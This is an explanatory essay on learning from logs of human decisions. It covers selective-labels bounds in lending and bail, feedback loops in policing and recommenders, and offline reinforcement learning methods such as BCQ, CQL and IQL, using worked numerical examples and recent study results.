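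A harder objection is that the judges may not have been trying to minimise the outcome the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care specifically about violent crime or racial inequity. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant would lose their job in jail looks bad at estimating risk in this kind of comparison. Showing that the algorithm does better on several types of crime and on racial disparity answers part of the objection, but it can't account for aims that nobody recorded.

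Later work on New York City supports the claim that some judges misjudge risk. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The article wrongly infers that replacing judges with algorithms would be 20% more accurate, but the 20% is a share of judges. Rambachan stresses that whether algorithms would make better decisions depends on what the justice system is trying to achieve.

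### What differences between decision-makers can establish

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the identity of the officer who handled each file as an instrumental variable z, like the drone's earlier position in the previous section. Officers usually differ in how readily they approve applications, and they can affect the record only through the decision, because the log contains either the true outcome or nothing. The assignment of files to officers must also be unrelated to applicants' hidden qualities.

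Random assignment ensures this, but many workplaces don't assign cases at random. Senior doctors tend to see sicker patients, and people who answer a hotline at night may get different calls than their colleagues on the day shift.

Suppose the loan officer has a more lenient colleague, and each of them handles 1,000 randomly assigned applicants with the same file. The first officer's log contains 70 defaults and 500 refusals. Depending on what the refused applicants would have done, the true default rate could be anything from 7% to 57%. The colleague approves everyone who impresses at interview and 80% of the rest, which makes 900 loans and 250 defaults. With only 100 refusals, the true rate must be between 25% and 35%. Since the two groups of applicants are alike, the rate has to fall within both ranges. In general,

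max over z of P(D=1, Y=1 | x, z) ≤ P(Y=1 | x) ≤ min over z of [P(D=1, Y=1 | x, z) + P(D=0 | x, z)]

Chen and colleagues prove that the data can't narrow this range any further without more assumptions. In the example, the bank breaks even at 20%, so the range is narrow enough to show that lending to everyone with this file would lose money. If the bank broke even at 30%, it still wouldn't know whether to lend to them all.

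There is also a formula that gives a single number. With two officers, it divides the difference in their defaults per applicant by the difference in their approval rates:

(25% − 7%) / (90% − 50%) = 45%

The true rate is 30%. The formula instead gives the default rate among the 400 additional people the lenient colleague approves, 350 of whom didn't impress at interview. That rate equals the rate for all applicants only if the gap between the officers' approval rates is unrelated to hidden risk. Here the gap is 10 percentage points for applicants who impress and 70 for those who don't.

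If the colleague had instead approved 100% and 20% of the two groups, 10 percentage points more of each, the formula would give (10% − 7%) / (60% − 50%), or exactly 30%. The log doesn't record who impressed the officers, so an analyst can't tell the two kinds of colleague apart. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right if and only if a condition of this kind holds, and they consider it implausible in many applications. The condition seems especially doubtful for loans, since strict and lenient officers will usually agree about the strongest applicants.

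An analyst could also extend the trend to an imaginary officer who approves everybody. A straight line through the first officer (50% approved, 7% defaulting) and the lenient colleague (90%, 25%) reaches 29.5% at full approval, which is very close to the true rate. But the trend could bend anywhere between 90% and 100% approval, and no existing record would show it.

Decision-makers may differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example in which three judges each decide whether 1,000 people, 600 of them negligent, are liable for an accident.

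| Judge | Negligent people found liable | Careful people found liable | Total found liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 20 | 59% |
| 2 | 420 | 120 | 54% |
| 3 | 330 | 180 | 51% |

Judge 1 finds the most people liable overall but the fewest careful people liable, so ranking these judges from strict to lenient is misleading. If the log showed whether someone had actually been negligent only after a finding of liability, the formula for a single number, applied to judges 1 and 3, would estimate the share of negligent people as (57% − 33%) / (59% − 51%), or 300%. An analyst would notice that error, but a milder difference in skill could produce a wrong answer that is believable. The bounds are much more reliable. The share is at least 57% based on judge 1's record and at most 82% based on judge 3's, and the true figure is 60%.

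When only a range is known for an outcome's probability, Chen and colleagues train a classifier to minimise the largest error the range allows. If there are two possible outcomes and the range straddles 50%, they train the classifier to predict the outcome that is more likely at the range's midpoint, and give that example less weight the closer the midpoint is to 50%.

They tested this on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They invented ten loan officers, assigned them to loans at random, and hid the outcomes of loans these officers would have refused. The more strongly a hidden factor influenced the officers' decisions, the more the new methods improved on training with the visible outcomes alone. The method based on ranges beat the one based on exact estimates even when the condition for exact estimates held, perhaps because a ratio of two small differences is hard to estimate. However,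 the officers were simulated, and the original dataset contained only approved applications, so it already had a selective labels problem.

Even without comparing decision-makers, an analyst can sometimes show that one rule is better than another. Suppose that 60% of applicants with identical files got a loan and repaid it. A rule that predicts repayment for these applicants will be right more often than one that predicts default, whatever the other 40% would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to fairness between two groups, measuring accuracy by the share of wrong classifications and fairness by how similar the groups' approval rates are.

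Their test checks whether an existing algorithm could be on the frontier, where no other algorithm does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another. If no possible set of missing outcomes would put it there, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set. Identifying the frontier exactly requires the much stronger assumptions of overlap and no hidden confounding.

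### Filling the gaps with expert agreement

Comparing decision-makers helps only where they disagree. Where they all refuse, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating their agreement as evidence about the outcome. They train a model to predict the human decision, which the log contains for every case. If the predicted chance that a case has a recorded outcome is below 5%, they use the prediction implied by the experts' decision as the outcome. For all other cases, they use the real outcomes.

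One test of filling in missing labels used data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 83,311 referrals concerning 47,305 children. Call workers decide whether a report needs investigating, and the data show whether a child is placed outside the home within two years only for investigated cases. Filling in the missing labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the model could predict very few decisions not to investigate with the required confidence.

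The researchers then altered the data so that every case with a predicted chance of investigation of 90% or less was uninvestigated and harmless. A model trained only on observed outcomes then did badly on the uninvestigated cases, and a test using only observed outcomes couldn't detect this. Adding the experts' judgement fixed the model's poor performance. But the alteration guaranteed that the experts were right, so we can't learn from the experiment how often real experts are right when they agree.

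Agreement is also hard to measure, because usually only one expert sees each case. If a single worker handles all the calls from one area and always dismisses them, a model will confidently predict those dismissals even though no other worker has judged those calls. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one worker's cases counted slightly more. They accept a prediction as agreement only if it doesn't depend on a single worker or a small group.

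In the hotline data, this method identified cases that call workers consistently treated as high-risk but a model trained on placements did not. Workers also look for dangers that don't lead to removal from the home, and an investigator's visit may itself make a child safer. Including the workers' judgement improved the model's precision on these cases. The method is therefore useful even where outcomes are recorded, if they capture only part of what the experts care about.

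The method fails when experts agree because they share a prejudice. Suppose loan officers refuse 98% of applicants from one neighbourhood, where 15% of people would default. Of 1,000 applicants, 20 get loans, and three of them default. The method records all 980 refused applicants as defaults too. Only 17 of the 1,000 records then show a repaid loan, so a model trained on them learns that nearly everyone in the neighbourhood defaults.

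De-Arteaga and colleagues say that shared knowledge can't be told apart from shared error using only data on decisions. Their method does ignore weaker biases. With a 5% cut-off, it would not fill in labels for either group if officers refused 70% of one and 40% of the other. They suggest comparing how often the model makes each prediction for different groups, but a gap could reflect a real difference in risk, and only someone who knows the field can judge whether it does.

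Inconsistent decisions are more useful than consistent ones for correcting a bias. Using a model of decision-making, Cowgill (2020) concludes in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that an algorithm can remove a bias in its training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough, because noise sometimes gives a chance to people whom the bias would normally exclude. If the decisions are too consistent, the algorithm preserves the bias or makes it worse.

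### When the agent's decisions create the next log

Once an agent starts making decisions, it also determines which outcomes its developers can use to retrain it. Retraining eventually corrects an agent that is too optimistic. The bank that approved all 1,000 applicants lost $500,000, but its next log will show that 30% of them defaulted. An agent that is too pessimistic refuses people who would have repaid, and because they never receive loans, the next log contains no repayments that would reveal the mistake.

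Bad luck alone can make a lender permanently underestimate a group. Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, and makes ten loans to a group in which 90% would repay. There is a 7% chance that three or more of the ten default. If the lender then stops lending to the group, its estimate stays at 70% or less because it records no new repayments. An overestimate of a worse group, caused by good luck, would not last, since the lender would keep lending and see more defaults.

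*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out the best policy for a lender that sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves, when applicants are indistinguishable and arrive one at a time. If later profits count for less than earlier ones, the lender should start out lenient, because early loans also provide information, and raise the estimated repayment rate it requires towards the break-even point as outcomes accumulate. It may still stop lending to a group that would have been profitable after enough bad luck. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should never reduce the chance of approval to zero, which in practice means approving some applicants at random. Wei also cites earlier work showing that a fixed cut-off on a model's score can leave every later policy worse than it could have been.

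The loop can be harder to notice if the log fills in missing outcomes automatically. Medical datasets often count untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, warn about this practice, citing heart disease, for which doctors test women too rarely. Suppose 20% of both men and women have a condition, and doctors test a random half of the men and a random quarter of the women. The log will show the condition in 10% of men and 5% of women. If a hospital then distributes tests in proportion to the risk predicted from this log, men will keep getting twice as many. If it tests the people with the highest predicted risk first, women may get hardly any, and their recorded rate will fall further.

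Chang and Wiens try to undo this by estimating the missing results. Their method trains a model on tested patients and uses it to guess the results for untested patients. It then retrains on both groups, and lowers its guesses most for untested patients who had a high chance of getting a test. In simulations, and in a sepsis task that combined real patient data with simulated testing policies, this reduced the difference in accuracy between groups of patients without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. The method assumes that the record contains the information needed to predict the illness, and it can't learn anything about patients whom doctors would never test.

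Predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, has a similar problem. As Wei notes, police discover crimes only where they patrol, so the records can set off a runaway feedback loop. A simple model of this is an urn that starts with six red balls for crimes recorded in the north of a city and four blue balls for crimes recorded in the south. Each day, we draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the patrol to the district it represents. If the patrol finds a crime, we add another ball of the same colour.

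Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime. The north's share of patrols, averaged over many such cities, stays at 60%, so the records never correct the initial imbalance. In any one city, the share drifts for a while and then settles at a level that depends mostly on the first few discoveries. In about one city in 12, the north ends up with more than 80% of patrols. The crime figures appear to justify the patrols, because most of the recorded crime comes from the north.

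If the north has more crime, it eventually gets almost all the patrols. If it has twice as much, the number of blue balls grows roughly with the square root of the number of red ones. Starting from one ball of each colour, the south will typically have about 100 recorded crimes by the time the north has 10,000. The south's share of recorded crime is then about 1%, although a third of the crime happens there. A department that always patrolled the district with more recorded crime would get there faster, because it would never patrol the south again.

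Wei mentions a known correction, importance sampling, which divides the count for each discovered crime by the probability that police were there to find it. If the north gets 80% of patrols, a crime found there counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a crime found in the south counts as 1/0.2, or 5. These weights offset the difference in patrols, so the totals come to reflect how much crime each district has. The correction works only if the department records the probabilities it used and keeps sending some patrols to every district. Real departments also get reports from residents, which depend less on where patrols go. These reports should weaken the feedback loop, but people in some districts may be less willing to call the police.

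Websites create the same loop when they record clicks, because nobody can click on an article the site didn't show them. Suppose two articles would each interest 10% of readers, and the site shows one to 900 people and the other to 100. The first gets about 90 clicks and the second about 10. A recommender trained to show whatever got the most clicks will show the first article even more often, as in the urn.

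Dividing clicks by the number of times the site displayed each article removes this error but leaves two others. First, an article that interests 10% of readers has a 12% chance of getting no clicks in its first 20 displays, and if the site then drops it, the log will never show that readers were interested. Second, the site chooses who sees each article. If it shows a football article only to football fans and 20% of them click, the log doesn't show that only 2% of other readers would have clicked. An agent that learns from this log to put the article on everyone's front page makes the same mistake as the bank.

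## Guessing the value of actions nobody tried

A site that never displayed an article has no clicks from which to judge it. An agent that learns from outcomes has a similar gap at almost every step, because people have usually left many actions untried in any given situation. Even if there are no hidden confounders, so the log is a reliable guide to the actions people did try, the agent can still go badly wrong because it has to assign some value to the actions they didn't.

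### How taking the maximum selects errors

Most methods of offline reinforcement learning build on Q-learning, which starts with arbitrary action values and corrects them one log entry at a time. For an entry with situation x, action a, reward r and next situation x′, the update is

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(x, a) + α × [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(x′, a′)]

Here α sets the size of each correction, and γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket adds the reward received to the estimated value of the best next action. The log contains x, a, r and x′, but the maximum covers every possible action a′, including those nobody took in x′.

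If the agent stores its estimates in a table, an untried action keeps whatever number the developer put there at the start. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) prove in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that Q-learning then finds the best policy for an imaginary world, in which an untried action ends the episode and gives that starting number as the reward. A neural network instead extrapolates from similar situations and actions. Its estimates can be far off, a problem Fujimoto and colleagues call extrapolation error.

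These errors can be too high or too low, but choosing the highest estimate favors those that are too high. Suppose a situation has ten untried actions, each with a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is 0, but the highest of the ten will be about 1.54 on average. With two actions it would be 0.56, and with a hundred about 2.5. If people often took an eleventh action that the agent correctly values at 1, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten looks better and the agent chooses an action worth 0 instead.

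The update also passes these errors back to earlier steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and every reward is 0. At each step, the network guesses that ten untried actions are worth about as much as the logged one, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The best action at the last step looks worth 1.54. One step earlier, the logged action appears to lead to 0.99 × 1.54, and the best of the untried actions looks better than that by another 1.54. Over 20 steps, the total is

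1.54 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 28

although nothing the agent could do is worth more than 0.

An agent that can act would soon correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting a disappointing result and lowering its estimate. In the same way, the bank that approved everyone would see the defaults in its next log. Overestimates can even help during such training, because they lead the agent to explore. An agent learning from a fixed log can't try the action, so it never gets the result that would correct its estimate.

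### Same data, different results

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training two agents with a standard algorithm called DDPG on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The first agent controlled the robot and learned as it went. The second learned at the same time from the same stored experience, but never controlled the robot during training. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable.

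In two other tests, the second agent also did worse than the policy that produced its data. In one, it learned from a million steps taken by an agent that had explored widely. In the other, it learned from a trained expert's data, but it overestimated the value of actions the expert didn't take and quickly switched to them.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied such pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled both animals' movement developed adequate vision. After 100 million steps of training, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some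 actions, and the errors grew during training.

To test whether passing errors back was the cause, the researchers trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets. This eliminated the extra overestimation, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. The update therefore makes the problem worse, but the root cause seems to be the network's poor guesses about actions that are rare in the data. Even if training doesn't involve a maximum, the agent still picks the action with the highest estimate when it acts, so it may choose an action because it has overestimated its value.

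In another experiment, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a well-trained active agent. The active agent stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. In the standard setup, extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

The passive agent did better when the active agent took more random actions, because the data then covered more of the alternatives. The gap between the two agents also shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. People seldom act at random, and a hospital can't easily let an agent practise on patients, so logs of human decisions probably resemble the harder cases.

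### Three ways to avoid untried actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' solution, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the agent close to logged actions. In its simplest form, it changes only the maximum:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(x, a) + α × [r + γ × max over a′ logged in x′ of Q(x′, a′)]

If actions have predictable effects and the log consists of complete episodes, this provably finds the best policy that uses only logged actions. That policy is at least as good as the one that produced the log, and it can be better than any single episode. For example, suppose one patient received a good first treatment and a bad second one, while another patient, who was in the same condition after the first treatment, received a good second one. The agent can combine the two good treatments. When effects involve chance, a few examples of an action may be misleading, and the guarantee no longer holds.

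Exact matches are rare when actions are continuous, so the practical version trains a model to generate actions that people might have taken in x. It then draws n candidates from the model, adjusts each by at most Φ and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. This amounts to behavioural cloning when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when n is very large and Φ is too large to limit the adjustment.

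BCQ was the only method in the experiments to match or beat the policy behind the data in every task, though cloning did best when the data came from an expert. BCQ also did much better than a demonstrator who acted at random 30% of the time and imprecisely the rest. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up on Atari, found that when a single policy had produced all the data, even the existing methods designed for fixed data failed to outperform that policy.

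Conservative Q-learning (CQL) allows the agent to consider any action but lowers the estimated values of those that are rare in the log. A common version chooses Q to minimise

λ × average of [log Σ exp Q(x, a′) − Q(x, a)] + ½ × average of [Q(x, a) − target]²

The averages are over log entries, a is the logged action, and the sum covers all possible actions a′. The target is the bracket from the Q-learning update. The logarithm of the sum behaves like a smooth maximum, so the first term lowers the highest value estimates and raises the estimates for the actions people took. λ sets how conservative the estimates are. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the estimates give a lower bound on the policy's real value under certain conditions, including slow changes to the policy during training.

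The size of the underestimate depends on how much the new policy π differs from the behaviour policy, written b here. For a single decision, ignoring approximation error, it is λ times

Σ (π(a | x) − b(a | x))² / b(a | x)

as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. If clinicians chose treatment A 90% of the time and treatment B 10%, the sum is 0.11 for always choosing A and 9 for always choosing B. B therefore has to look considerably better than A before the agent will switch to it completely.

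Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the guesses by never asking what an untried action is worth. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced the method, and *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) sets out its three steps. It learns a value V(x) for each situation as well as the action values:

1. Fit Q(x, a) to r + γ × V(x′), which contains no maximum over actions.
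2. Fit V(x) to the values of the logged actions by minimising the average of w × (Q(x, a) − V(x))², where the weight w is τ if Q(x, a) is above V(x) and 1 − τ if it is below.
3. Train the policy by cloning, but multiply the weight of each logged decision by exp(β × (Q(x, a) − V(x))), so that better decisions count for more.

With τ = 0.5, V(x) is the average value of the logged actions, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. If a quarter of the logged actions are worth 10 and the rest 0, V(x) is 2.5 at τ = 0.5, 4.4 at 0.7 and 7.5 at 0.9. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a compromise between using the best logged actions and avoiding the noise in a finite sample. With β = 0 the method is ordinary cloning, and with β = 3 a decision worth one point more than another gets about 20 times the weight.

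### What caution costs

These methods work best if people made good decisions reasonably often. Suppose a good decision is worth 10 and any other is worth 0. Suppose also that BCQ draws ten candidates in proportion to how often people chose them, without adjusting them, and that IQL uses τ = 0.9. The table shows what happens as good decisions become rarer.

| Good decisions in the log | Chance that BCQ considers one | CQL's penalty for always making one | IQL's value for the situation |
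|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 3λ | 7.5 |
| 10% | 65% | 9λ | 5.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 99λ | 0.8 |

In the last row, IQL may still learn to make the good decision in this situation, because the third step gives that decision a very large weight. But IQL values the situation at only 0.8, so the agent has little incentive to steer towards it. If nobody ever made the good decision, all three methods will generally miss it or come close only by luck.

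*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* measured this drawback for CQL on simulated walking and running robots. The logs mixed an expert's actions with random ones, and CQL's performance fell as the random share increased. The drop may partly reflect having fewer expert actions to learn from. But CQL also treats common actions as safe, so it keeps the agent close to bad decisions when they make up most of the log.

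Developers can't check from the log whether the caution was justified. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that other researchers built from intensive-care records. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, but only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations appear more than 20 times in the records. The simulator relies on assumptions for the rest. By default, it assumes that a rare treatment has the average effect of the common treatments in that state, but it can also be set to assume that the rare treatment kills the patient.

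| Policy | Patients who get a rare treatment | Survival if rare treatments kill | Survival if they have average effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% |
| Random treatment | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% |
| BCQ | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| CQL | 3.6% | 76.2% | 78.5% |
| IQL | 1.5% | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| BCQ, common treatments only | 0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

Under the default rule, choosing treatments at random is about as good as following the clinicians, which reflects the rule more than it reflects medicine. The real effects could be better than average, so even the last column isn't an upper limit. Alif and colleagues compared pairs of policies in which at least one sometimes used a rare treatment. One policy was better regardless of the rare treatments' effects in only 6.6% of these pairs. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than common ones raised this share to 46.3%,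 but half of the added conclusions would fail if the rare treatments had even 9% of the largest benefit the data allow.

### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

Caution can also help agents when the recorded rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) altered the rewards in standard logs by setting them all to zero, drawing them at random, or reversing the sign of the true reward so that good behaviour appeared bad. They trained about 16,000 agents with five methods, and several methods still learned to behave well.

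The results below are for ATAC, a provably cautious method. An expert scores roughly 100. The first log comes from a half-trained policy, the second from policies at many stages of training, and the third from a mixture of half-trained and expert policies.

| Log | Average in log | Clone | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
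| Hopper, many stages | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Running robot, mixed | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first log, agents with any of the wrong rewards did much better than the clone and slightly better than the agent with the true reward. This is because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so bad episodes are short and long ones mostly contain good hopping. A cautious agent treats anything outside the log as terrible, and to stay inside it for long, the agent has to keep the robot from falling, whatever the rewards are. The robots in the log stayed up for 457 steps on average, while with every wrong reward, ATAC's stayed up for nearly the full 1,000.

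Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the log a survival instinct. They illustrate it with a grid where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped early when an agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A cautious method found the key with all three wrong rewards. A clone failed because it copied what was common at each step without considering whether that would lead out of the log later.

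The survival instinct isn't enough when an agent can stay close to the logged behaviour in many ways. The second Hopper log contains more varied behaviour, so the agent needs the true reward to distinguish good actions from those that are only safe. The running robot's episodes all last 1,000 steps however badly it runs, so surviving provides no guidance. Varied data can make an agent more dependent on having the right reward, which goes against the usual advice to collect data that are as varied as possible.

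Li and colleagues prove a theorem about when a wrong reward does little harm. Apart from requiring rewards to be between −1 and 1, its conditions are roughly these:

- **Coverage.** The log includes every situation and action that the truly best policy would reach, and not too rarely.
- **Positive bias.** Consider the policies that come close to maximising the logged reward while almost never leaving the log. Under the true reward, each of them falls short of the best policy by at most ε, plus an amount proportional to the tolerance δ used for "close" and "almost".
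- **Regularity.** Leaving the log slightly can raise the logged reward only slightly. If κ(δ) is the most a policy can gain by using the tolerance δ, it must be bounded and shrink to zero as δ does. The log must also cover the policy that maximises the logged reward without leaving it.
- **Enough caution.** The method must still do well if actions outside the log carry a penalty of about K/δ, where K is an upper bound on κ(δ).

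With high probability, the agent then falls short of the best policy by at most ε, plus a term of order δ + κ(δ), plus an error that vanishes as the log grows. Its chance of reaching situations outside the log, with later steps counting for less, is at most δ + κ(δ) plus a similar vanishing error. The proof shows that a cautious method in effect maximises the logged reward while staying inside the log, so the reward hardly matters if every policy that does this is good.

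A log from an optimal expert has this positive bias, because the only way to stay inside it is to do what the expert did. Less skilled people can also produce such a log if someone stops them whenever things start to go wrong, much as a driving instructor does with a second brake pedal. In a hospital log, however, an episode can end because the patient died or because the patient recovered, so an agent's tendency to prolong episodes could be harmful unless the developer treats the two endings differently.

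The theorem covers ATAC and several other methods, but Li and colleagues don't prove it for CQL or IQL. In practice, both were less reliable with wrong rewards. On a log from a half-trained walking robot, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones.

The agents also had some indirect help in the experiments. For each wrong reward, the researchers chose how cautious the method should be by testing the trained agents against the true reward. A developer with no true reward to test against might not find the right level of caution. The researchers also removed the entries in which the robot fell, so that falling would count as leaving the log. That change doesn't explain the result by itself, because ATAC with the true reward scored only 88.1 on the first log after the same entries were removed.

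These results make some benchmark successes harder to interpret. A method can score well on a log like the first one without having learned anything from the rewards, and the score alone doesn't reveal this. Li and colleagues recommend also training each method on wrong rewards, as a control. They estimate a log's positive bias as

best achievable score / (best achievable score − worst score with a wrong reward)

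If the best score is 100, this gives about 12 for the first log in the table and 1.7 for the third. When the number is high, a good result is weak evidence that the method can improve on people's decisions by learning from outcomes.

The same tendency makes agents avoid other actions that people rarely or never took. If loan officers almost never lent to people from one neighbourhood, a cautious agent will avoid lending there too, even if the developer changes the rewards to encourage it. Li and colleagues warn that changing the rewards can't easily correct social biases of this kind.

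### Recent benchmark results

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on 114 logs, and no method was best everywhere. On tasks with continuous actions, ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at a time, did best overall. CQL came last overall on these tasks but third on Atari. BCQ was best on logs from scripted controllers and did poorly on Atari. IQL had the highest typical score on logs from agents trained by reinforcement learning.

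CQL came last on the continuous tasks, but probably not because of a faulty implementation, since its original code performed about as well as Omi and colleagues' version. On Atari, one of the simplest methods did best. It discards the lower-scoring episodes and clones the behavior in the rest. Ordinary cloning came second.

Seven of the logs came from people controlling robots, mostly in simulation. ACT was again the best on these, and IQL was much less competitive than on logs from trained agents. Seven logs are too few to be sure, but they suggest that a method's success on machine-made data is a poor guide to how it will do with human decisions. Rankings also transferred poorly between other data sources, such as scripted controllers and trained agents.

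The choice of benchmark and settings can change which method performs best. In random selections of 10 to 15 continuous tasks, a method other than the overall winner came first about 20–25% of the time. On 49 shared logs, IQL overtook BCQ after the researchers tuned both. They tried about 200 settings for most combinations of method and log, and scored each setting by running the agent in the simulator. Most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but even that many could not be run on patients.

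### Mistaking luck for skill

Some methods, such as the Decision Transformer, avoid estimating action values by learning to predict the logged action from the situation and the total reward that followed. The developer then specifies a high total, and the model imitates what people did when they got one. On the first Hopper log, Li and colleagues' Decision Transformer scored between 62 and 64 with the true reward and with each of the three wrong ones, so its success there depended little on the reward.

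This approach fails when good results come from luck. Suppose people can take a sure 1 or a gamble that wins 10 one time in ten and loses 5 otherwise. The gamble loses an average of 3.5 (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5). In a log of 1,000 decisions, half of them gambles, about 50 people win 10. Everyone who got 10 had gambled, so a model asked for 10 will always gamble.

The model has learned

P(a | x, result) ∝ P(a | x) × P(result | x, a)

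which is how likely people were to have taken an action, given how things turned out. A good decision depends on how things will turn out on average after the action. The two questions have the same answer if each action always leads to the same result, but not when chance is involved. Asking for 1 instead of 10 would fix this example, but in a real task the developer doesn't know which totals an agent can achieve reliably.

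Cloning only the best episodes has the same weakness. The top 10% of this log is the 50 winning gambles and 50 of the sure choices, so the clone gambles half the time and averages −1.25. A clone of only the top 5% always gambles. The strong Atari results for filtered cloning therefore may not carry over to medicine or lending, where a bad decision often turns out well.

Learning action values handles this example correctly, because it averages the wins and losses before comparing the actions. IQL keeps this order by averaging over chance when it fits Q and favouring the better actions only when it fits V. But the average is unreliable when there is little data. If the log contains only two gambles, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them won, in which case gambling looks worth 2.5 or more.

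*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) tests a similar gamble and a version of Connect Four in which the agent moves first and can always win by playing perfectly. The agent can also try to win quickly by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column, but this works only if the opponent fails to block, which rarely happens. A log contains some of these quick wins, and nothing keeps a model from copying them if it is prompted only for a win. The paper instead groups similar episodes in a way that doesn't depend on luck, then prompts the model for a high average result across the group. A lucky win is then averaged with the many losses that followed the same moves.

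## Hidden causes that make good treatments look harmful

Averaging over many cases reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of unrecorded reasons for a choice. In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who badly needed care.

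*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says this explanation is probable and adds that people with asthma may also notice breathing problems earlier and get to a doctor sooner.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the researchers judged them too risky to use. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project and found the same asthma pattern. The model's 46 features included medical history, laboratory tests and X-ray findings, but not the care each patient later received. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason.

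An expert can delete the asthma term or reverse its sign, but the log doesn't show the correct value. The log gives P(death | asthma) under the care doctors chose, but the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)), and doctors probably sent few such patients home.

A treatment can look harmful even when the log records it. Intensive-care doctors manage acute kidney injury with fluids or with furosemide, a drug that increases urine output. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* describes a model that associated both treatments with a higher risk of kidney injury. When the researchers compared treated patients with untreated ones at the same predicted risk, both treatments appeared to lower the risk slightly over the next 60 hours. An agent that mistook the model's associations for effects would avoid two treatments that probably help. The matched comparison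 may also be wrong, because it can match patients only on recorded information.

Doctors' rules of thumb can cause similar errors. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* discusses treatments that start once a test result passes a round number. If that number is too high, untreated patients just below it can do worse than treated patients just above it. A model that doesn't know about the treatment would then learn that a worse test result means a lower risk.

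### Why a larger log doesn't help

The earlier example of 1,000 patients, in which nobody recorded severity, has the same problem. On average, 63.5% of the 500 treated patients survived, compared with 85% of the 500 untreated ones, so treatment looks harmful. But it helps, because on average 77.5% of the 1,000 patients would survive if all were treated, compared with 65% if none were.

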